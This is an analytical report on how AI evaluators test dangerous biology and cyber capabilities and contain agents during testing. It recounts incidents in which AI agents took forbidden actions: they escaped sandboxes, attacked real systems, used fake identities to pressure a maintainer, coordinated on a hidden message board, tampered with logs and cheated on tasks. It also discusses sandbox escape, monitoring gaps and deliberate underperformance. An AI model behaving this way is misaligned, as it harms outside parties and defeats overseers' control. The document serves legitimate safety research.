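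The two studies' results may differ partly because of the kind of help people needed. Models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for cloning. People using them ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

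Better use of the models might have helped, but the evidence is mixed. AISI says that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two in cell culture. Even a correlation would not show that the model helped, since more determined participants may consult a model more and may also have done better even without it.

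The trial tested models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks, so the results cannot rule out danger from the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

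Evaluators also can't learn much about experts from a trial of novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves and let experts try far more designs than before. An evaluator worried about a well-equipped laboratory would need a trial with experts in both groups and a harder task.

Uplift studies are the most expensive of these tests. Participants in the Boston trial attended an average of 37 sessions, so the researchers had to pay for around 22,600 hours of their time, plus staff, equipment and materials. A large study can show that a model helps significantly, or rule out help above a certain size, but the models tested may be out of date before the results come out.

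### How evaluators build and score a cyber range

Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to the real danger, because attacking a simulated network takes many of the same skills as attacking a real one. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses that an agent attacks over many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines divided among four smaller networks. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to explore, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and take sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

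*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps as grouped into nine milestones. AISI usually reports the average number of steps completed over ten runs. This gives credit for partial progress, so evaluators can see models improving before any of them finishes. But the average doesn't show whether any run succeeded, so readers also need the number of completed attacks. If one run completes all 32 steps and nine stop at step 16, the average is 17.6. Ten runs that all stop at step 17 or 18 could have the same average without a successful theft.

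In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By May, a newer version of the model had completed it in six of ten attempts and AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Both ranges were small networks with no active defenders, so AISI began building harder ones.

The hardest of these is "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls. AISI planted a route for the attacker to find in its earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has none, so a model has to discover a route that the designers did not intend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

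Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Running it is much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to succeed, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

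GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would do that less than one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, but that count leaves out runs that did not finish, so it is slightly harder to interpret. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, so it is worth checking AISI's technical report for its effect before relying on the figures.

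Without human help, the models broke into a network that followed many recommended security practices, which is strong evidence of danger. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at its Critical level. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results indicate what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Failure on a range is much weaker evidence. A model that cannot complete an attack alone might still help a skilled person complete one. A real network may also be easier to attack than a carefully secured range, or harder if people are watching it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators should go beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive targets and include active defenders. RAND also saw one model exploit progress that another model had already made on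 the same system, which saved time and money. A range that always starts from a clean network would not test for that danger.

### When a test becomes too easy

After the models solved Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test cannot support a claim of safety, because the models all pass it. If the test was easy to begin with, passing it does not show that a model is dangerous either.

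The same thing had already happened to AISI's shorter cyber tasks. The Decoder reported that every leading model had been fully solving the basic ones since at least February 2026. By May, Mythos Preview was succeeding every time on all six tasks that AISI thought would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI kept a tight limit on how much text each model could process, partly because it couldn't calculate a time horizon from the high scores models got without the limit.

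One remedy is to prepare tests at several levels of difficulty, including some that no current model can pass. The security company Irregular does this. Its September 2026 report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model had solved 20 of the 22 short challenges in one suite at least once. In a suite built around real software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none in the top category, "Elite", so that category could still show improvement. The model's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that designers may misjudge which tasks a model will find difficult.

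AISI has similarly added ranges that fall between its oldest and its hardest in difficulty. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. The models performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. If AISI had used only that range, it would have learned that both models failed, but not that an open-weight model had caught up with one of June's leading closed models.

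### When the answers are in the training data

A model may also score well because its training data included the answers. Developers train models on huge collections of internet text, which can include published test questions, solutions and descriptions of known software flaws. Evaluators call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar tasks but has memorised the answers to half of a 100-task test. It will get those 50 right, plus 20 of the others, and score 70%.

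If a model saw a test's answers during training, known as contamination, a high score is weaker evidence of danger. A low score is still useful, because a model that fails after seeing some of the answers would probably have done worse without them. Contamination can also hide progress, because a much more skilled new model may score only slightly higher than an old one that memorised the test.

Evaluators can keep their questions private, as AISI does, or write new ones from events after training, to reduce the chance that a model has memorised the answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post by noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt using flaws from the previous three months. Memorisation might account for some of the difference, but the newer flaws might also be harder, and the two scores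 are not enough to separate these explanations.

Testing models on real systems with undiscovered flaws avoids the problem more completely, because there is no existing solution to memorise. It also costs more and may leave evaluators responsible for a working attack on software that people use. Even with new tasks, evaluators need to check how a model reached its answer. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

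### When a test leaves out the hard step

Evaluators often divide a dangerous activity into smaller tasks, because these are cheaper to run and easier to score. But a model can pass most of them without being able to do the one that matters. For example, a joint American and British evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K3, published by the US standards agency NIST, included a test of how far models could get in exploiting software flaws. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The most capable models achieved this in 20 of 41 attempts on average, and Kimi K3 never did. A score that gave generous credit for the earlier stages would have made that difference look smaller.

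Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. These failures suggest that tests of separate tasks overestimate the risk, because a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores imply. Irregular concludes the opposite, that such tests underestimate the risk. They could do so later, if a new model learned to combine skills that its predecessors already had and the scores hardly changed.

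Evaluators may also be wrong about which step is hard. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Molecular cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. If the researchers had tested only cell culture, they would have measured AI's effect on a step that was not the main obstacle. A small pilot with participants who resemble the people evaluators are worried about can reveal such mistakes, although Hong's team ran pilots and still overestimated how many people would succeed.

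### When the result belongs to another version

Developers often give evaluators a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its development, and then keep changing the model. ARC's 2023 tests of GPT-4 had this weakness, and the problem persists. The Mythos Preview checkpoint that completed Cooling Tower in May 2026 was newer than the one AISI had described in April. No model had completed that range before. AISI concluded that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release.

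A test result depends on a model's safeguards and settings as well as its weights. Constantin reports that AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in mid-November, using a copy from shortly before the launch with its safeguards off. To apply the result to the public product, an evaluator would need to know what OpenAI changed before the launch and how well the safeguards work. In a long human trial, the model can also change partway through, as it did when Hong and colleagues gave participants access to GPT-5 on the day of its release. Their records of which models participants used, and when, make it possible to check how much the newer models could have affected the result.

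## Containing the system while it is tested

To measure a system's full ability, evaluators have to give it realistic tools and switch off some of its safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy. Both steps make the test more dangerous. But if they restrict the system too tightly, it may fail because it lacks something a real attacker would have. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical in cyber tests, since real attackers use the internet.

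In the summer of 2026, AISI and OpenAI both reported that agents had attacked real targets during their tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures about their own models.

Researchers had discussed containment for years under the name "boxing", which meant keeping an advanced AI on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only through a narrow channel, such as text. In 2002 the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two online conversations and each time persuaded the volunteer guarding it to let it out. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined boxing for an AI that only answers questions. An agent in a cyber test is harder to box because it has to run code, install software and use a network.

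### The layers of containment

The basic safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a tested system can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when an agent uses a tool, for example to run code, the action takes place inside the sandbox. The model's weights are usually on other servers, so they need separate protections.

The sandbox is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a physical one. It should hold nothing valuable, and evaluators can delete it after the run. They also need to consider what an agent could learn from it. In April 2026, AISI reported placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

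Network limits control which other computers the sandbox can contact. The safest approach is to start with no connections and add only those a task needs. Evaluators also have to account for indirect connections. If a sandbox has no internet access but can use an internal service that does, that service is part of the boundary and needs the same protection.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give an agent access to other systems. Ideally, each run has its own credentials, which work only for the resources in that task and expire when the run ends. If runs share credentials, an agent in one test may be able to interfere with another test, and investigators will find it harder to work out which agent did what.

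Live monitoring means checking the agent's actions while the test is running. Other AI models usually do most of this, because a long run produces more text than people can read. They can also examine the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor needs to run where the agent cannot alter it.

To stop runs quickly, evaluators also need a switch that covers every copy of the agent, a rule for when to use it, and someone on duty with the authority to use it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes plans for tools that would let its staff halt tests by type of agent or task. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

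Layers of containment help much more when they are independent. Suppose each of three barriers fails in one run out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in about one run in a million. But a single flaw could defeat all three if they rely on the same software, and the chance might then stay close to one in a hundred. Even with independent barriers, the one-in-a-million figure understates the risk from a capable agent, which may search for weaknesses instead of running into them at random.

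### Matching containment to ability

Evaluators have to choose the containment before they know what the system can do. They can start from its predecessor's abilities, but they should allow for a large improvement, since AISI has seen abilities jump between two checkpoints of the same model.

Containment should also allow for changes in how models behave. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox and returned to the user. A newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A barrier might therefore have worked for years mainly because no model had seriously tried to get past it.

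Evaluators can test directly whether an agent can escape its sandbox. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it called the first benchmark to measure this systematically. Such a test needs a second, stronger barrier around the sandbox. If the agent escapes, evaluators know not to rely on that kind of sandbox in later tests.

The containment a test needs depends on the task as well as the model. A set of written biology questions needs no network access, although evaluators still have to protect the answers. An agent designing a plasmid may need an isolated machine and a copy of a sequence database. For an agent with strong hacking skills, evaluators need every layer described above, because the skills they are testing could also defeat the containment.

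OpenAI now ties its rules to a model's ability in this way. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It applies its strictest security to all cyber work and everything involving Astra models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. Waiting for proof would have meant doing the most dangerous tests under the weaker controls.

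### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using a total of 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Both choices were common practice in tests of this kind.

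In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but judged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

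Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

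AISI identified several reasons why the agents went beyond the intended scope of the task. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the task within that scope. The misconfiguration cannot be the full explanation, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit their use of the internet, and it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

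AISI also had no live monitoring designed for this test. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour, but a faster shutdown would have made little difference because the agents had already been active for about three days. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

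AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions, and a review of how it designs tests. It now expects staff to justify internet access each time instead of having it by default. It is also adding checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. The institute described this as the first phase of the work.

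### The Hugging Face incident

AISI had already given the agents the internet access they misused, so none of them broke out of its sandbox or tried to. Earlier the same month, OpenAI's agents left an environment meant to keep them offline, then compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks about exploiting software flaws, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, and those working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandboxes beforehand, but they all relied on a shared internal service for installing software, and that service had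 undiscovered flaws.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. They searched online for solutions to their tasks and expected to find them at Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

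Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a combined six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to keep monitoring records where agents cannot access them. An evaluator who assessed the risk from a single agent would have missed how much the agents could achieve by sharing discoveries.

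The choice of tasks contributed too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that one of the training runs used to make the model had rewarded similar attempts to probe its environment. Some agents recognised the activity as unethical and withdrew.

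OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The shared service failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained internet access.

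Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its models until 20 July, after a separate alert. An organisation that records everything its agents do may still miss an attack if nobody is responsible for comparing the warnings.

OpenAI had monitors that could read a model's chain of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved these monitors after studying the incident, so they may do less well with behaviour that nobody has seen before.

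OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym tests with the scaffold and instructions from its products. With these in place, the model's tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by more than a factor of 100. The result is preliminary, but clear instructions are an easy precaution. Telling an agent not to attack outsiders removes none of the tools it needs for the intended task, so the test should stay more realistic than it would with a filter that blocks all cyber work. Evaluators still need barriers in case an agent ignores the instructions.

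### Why monitoring can miss an incident

Irregular built a test in which the model had to help a malicious employee get into a fictional company's database. The name it invented for the company turned out to match a real internet domain, and Irregular had unintentionally left internet access on. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real company's systems for part of the test and attacked them, in some cases reaching a production database.

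Better checks before the test could have prevented this. Irregular now plans to check invented names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after the test is written. It has also expanded manual review and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

Incidents like this are hard to catch because the agent in a cyber test is supposed to steal passwords and break into machines, so an ordinary security monitor will raise the alarm constantly. The monitor has to detect whether the agent is attacking the right target. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

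If one run in 10,000 goes out of bounds and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff would have to look through about 100 false alarms to find the real one. A random sample of 100 runs would have only a 1% chance of including it. Irregular often has just 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which makes careful review even harder. A firm limit on what the agent can reach does not depend on anyone spotting the unusual run in time.

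### How OpenAI changed its containment

After the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company reviewed each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

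OpenAI began rebuilding its research systems on the assumption that an agent might take over any single machine or service. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. OpenAI designed these controls so that an agent cannot change its own network limits, even from a compromised service. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach.

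OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity with every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning in more detail. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could do a great deal in an hour, so the monitoring works best alongside barriers that slow the agent down.

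OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. At that rate, a test that spends $10,000 on running the model would need about $2,000 more for monitoring. The cost varies considerably between types of work, but it is small enough that an evaluator would need a good reason to leave monitoring out of a dangerous test.

In August, OpenAI still planned to let some high-risk work use a stored copy of internet content. By October, the company had said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation, protected by several layers of isolation.

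OpenAI then used its strongest models, with a large amount of computing power, to attack these defences. The models found weaknesses in the virtual machines, the network limits and the separation between tasks. This is evidence that such exercises work and that a careful redesign can still leave serious gaps. A later model might find more gaps, so OpenAI intends to repeat this testing continuously.

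By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes as the main protection during research, with closer attention to alignment and monitoring once staff begin using a model internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) similarly concludes that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a system. A safety review just before release would come too late to prevent incidents during development.

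### Choosing internet access for a cyber test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model can break into a simulated company network and plans to run the test 50 times. The model will probably need to read software manuals and download some public tools. The evaluator could give it access to the open internet, a list of approved sites or a simulated internet.

Open internet access gives the agent everything an outside attacker could find, so it will not fail because the evaluator forgot to provide something. But it also exposes real people to the agent. In AISI's incident, agents went out of bounds in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, 50 runs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one such run, compared with about 0.5% at Irregular's rate of one in 10,000. The evaluator cannot reliably predict which rate a new model will be closer to. Open access can also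 spoil the measurement, since the agent may find a published solution instead of solving the task.

An allow-list limits the agent to sites the evaluator has approved. This blocks most of the internet, but the remaining risk depends on what the agent can do on those sites. AISI's agent, for example, tried to insert its malicious code through GitHub, a code-sharing site that an evaluator might well approve because it has so many useful tools. The evaluator should therefore let the agent download files but not post, send messages or create accounts. An allow-list also makes the test less realistic, because an attacker can use resources that nobody thought to put on the list. The evaluator can recover some of that realism by reviewing blocked requests and approving the harmless ones.

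A simulated internet is a private set of copied web pages, software and invented people. As long as the sandbox contains the agent, it can attack or deceive anyone it finds there without harming real people. Evaluators can also use the simulation to study the behaviour that caused the incidents. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. However, a simulation takes work to build, goes out of date and may lack a page the agent needs. A model may also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently.

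For this test, the evaluator should begin with the simulated internet. If the model breaks into the network there, and the simulation has not made the task easier, the evaluator has shown that the model has the ability and gains little by taking more risk. If the model fails, the evaluator can read the records to see whether it lacked a tool or information, add what was missing and run the test again. If the simulation cannot supply what the model needs, download-only access through an allow-list is a reasonable next step. Open access is hard to justify, because the target is a simulated network and the evaluator can provide the manuals and tools in other ways. If the model still fails, the evaluator should publish the restrictions along with the score, since a real attacker would not face them.

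## Getting the model's best performance with prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Once evaluators have contained a system, they can try to draw out its full ability. Much of this requires no change to the model's weights. Evaluators can use a version that does not refuse, write clearer prompts, supply better tools, allow longer runs and let the model try many times. Attackers can do most of this with an ordinary customer account, so a test that leaves out these methods may understate the danger.

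AISI cites research that found such techniques can improve performance about as much as training a model with five to twenty times the computing power. The gains vary widely by model and task because each technique removes a different obstacle.

### Refusals, instructions and worked examples

Because refusals can hide what a model can do, evaluators test a helpful-only version where possible. Anthropic ran its cyber tasks on both the production and helpful-only versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Outside evaluators may have access only to the public model and have to work around its refusals one at a time, as METR did in 2023. A helpful-only version matters most for tasks that appear harmful and should make little difference to ordinary programming.

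Helpful-only training may leave a model with some reluctance to help. Redwood Research thinks the training probably removes a general aversion to harm, provided the developer includes some dangerous tasks in it. It is less effective against a model that deliberately underperforms on a few important tests.

Sometimes the prompt leaves out necessary information. In a 2024 test of exploiting software flaws, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 out of 1 when it had tools and 20 attempts at each task. The prompt had not mentioned that the program contained a flaw. When the testers added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, as a real attacker almost certainly would, its score rose to 0.72.

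Worked examples in the prompt help most when a model does not know what form its actions should take. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so when METR tested the pretrained version of GPT-4 as an agent, it included a demonstration of an agent at work. Examples could also make a strong model perform worse if it copies a human approach that suits it badly. Redwood raises this problem for training on human demonstrations, and it may apply to prompts too. AI agents can work differently from people. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, they checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

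### How Meta's cyber tests missed what GPT-4 Turbo could do

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests that included small programs with planted flaws. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to write an input too long for the space the program had set aside, so that the excess changed a nearby value. A model scored 1 for setting the value correctly and 0.5 for overwriting it with something else. Most models scored zero. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

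Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, showed how much the test's format had held the models back. Meta had given each model a whole source file and asked for a single answer in a fixed format, without letting it reason in writing or test the answer. A human researcher would run the program, see what happened and adjust.

Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model work this way. The model could look up parts of the code, run Python scripts to do arithmetic and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. When it reported success, Naptime checked the result automatically. They also reran Meta's original prompt, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tools from that of repeated attempts:

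| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Critics often describe this case as a rise from 5% to 100%, comparing Meta's published score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime's best. Most of the rise came from the tools and the room to reason, which took the model to 0.71 in a single attempt (the figure Barnett and Thiergart cite), and the rest came from repeated attempts. Without the tools, 20 attempts reached only 0.20, and all of those solutions were partial. Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.5 however often they repeated it.

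The Naptime scaffold barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance, probably because smaller models had trouble using several tools in sequence without a mistake. An evaluator who had tried it only on that model might have decided that tools hardly mattered and left them out when testing a model that could use them.

A better scaffold can also raise a score for the wrong reason. On Meta's more advanced memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but some of the programs contained an unintended, much easier way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, the model scored 0.55.

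Meta's conclusion may still have been right at the time. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. But Meta's low scores were poor evidence for its conclusion. In August 2024, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reported that Llama 3 405B did better than the comparison models at exploitation but showed no breakthrough ability. In the post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta listed the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that by 2025, AI systems were finding real flaws in production software that traditional methods had missed.

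### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR tried to measure the gains from elicitation on a wider range of work, so that evaluators would know how large a safety margin to allow. It collected 195 tasks in 12 groups, which tested general competence rather than dangerous capabilities. They included repairing broken servers, copying a simple web game, estimating quantities and answering hard science questions. METR tested a series of increasingly sophisticated agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task.

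The simplest scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python code. This agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the pretrained version of GPT-4 and on 30% with the version that OpenAI released in June 2023. OpenAI's post-training therefore raised the success rate by about as much as METR did by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

METR then kept the June model and improved the software around it. It adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of earlier actions, chose among them. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each figure had a margin of error of about six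 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points.

METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, other people will not easily make it dramatically more capable. It also found that two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simplest scaffold with the same model. A low score with a popular scaffold may therefore be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

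METR's estimates may have been too high. For some groups of tasks, it had checked beforehand that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one, which favours tasks that reveal differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so the 5% was probably too low.

Other limits suggest the opposite. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service and left several obvious techniques untried. OpenAI may also have already trained its models on work like METR's tasks, in which case performance on dangerous tasks might have more room to improve. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

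METR's gain of eight points is much smaller than the 66 points or more that Naptime added for GPT-4 Turbo, probably largely because the starting points differed. METR's simplest agent could already run code and see the result, while Meta's test allowed neither. Once a scaffold provides the basic tools a task needs, further improvements may bring much smaller gains, at least until models can use a more elaborate scaffold.

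### Scaffolds and longer runs since 2025

Later results confirm that a specialised scaffold can still make a large difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four of Anthropic's small network challenges, even with 30 attempts at each. But with five attempts at each of three larger simulated networks, it stole all the target data in two of them when it used Incalmo, a scaffold that handled the low-level details of the attack and left the model to decide the broader steps. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, and Anthropic noted that Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the four failures would have underestimated what the model could do with specialist software.

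Token budgets matter most for long tasks, where a model has to explore and recover from mistakes. For questions that depend on knowledge, extra thinking may add little. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet more tokens for thinking on four sets of biology questions, and it improved only on the set about laboratory protocols.

GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy show how many successes an evaluation can miss if its time limit is too short. If AISI had stopped every run at five hours, just before the fastest one finished, it would have recorded no successes. A 15-hour limit would have cut off at least half of the successful runs.

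In an example protocol, METR (2024) suggests giving the model a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. On The Last Ones, an expert's 20 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, so the model should get at least $4,000 of computing per run. Few runs will need that much, but with a generous limit the evaluator can check afterwards how a smaller one would have changed the score. METR did this in its 2024 experiment and found that its agents had stopped improving before 500,000 tokens.

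Evaluators can also spend the extra computing on several attempts and keep the best one. For some science and mathematics tests, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 256 answers and used another model to choose one, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. On a set of real software repairs, Anthropic had the model generate many solutions, threw out those that failed existing tests and ranked the rest. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports that this raised the success rate from 63.7% to 70.3%.

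### Why two groups got such different RE-Bench scores

Whether an evaluator allows several attempts can affect the score more than which model it tests. RE-Bench scores the solution the model starts from as 0 and an expert's solution as 1. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24 on a modified subset of four tasks, well below human performance. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) points out that METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from an older model, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic's own score for that model was 0.21. The two groups' scores for the same model therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the old model and the new one.

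Anthropic attributed the difference to its internal infrastructure and warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspected weaker elicitation but acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not investigated it.

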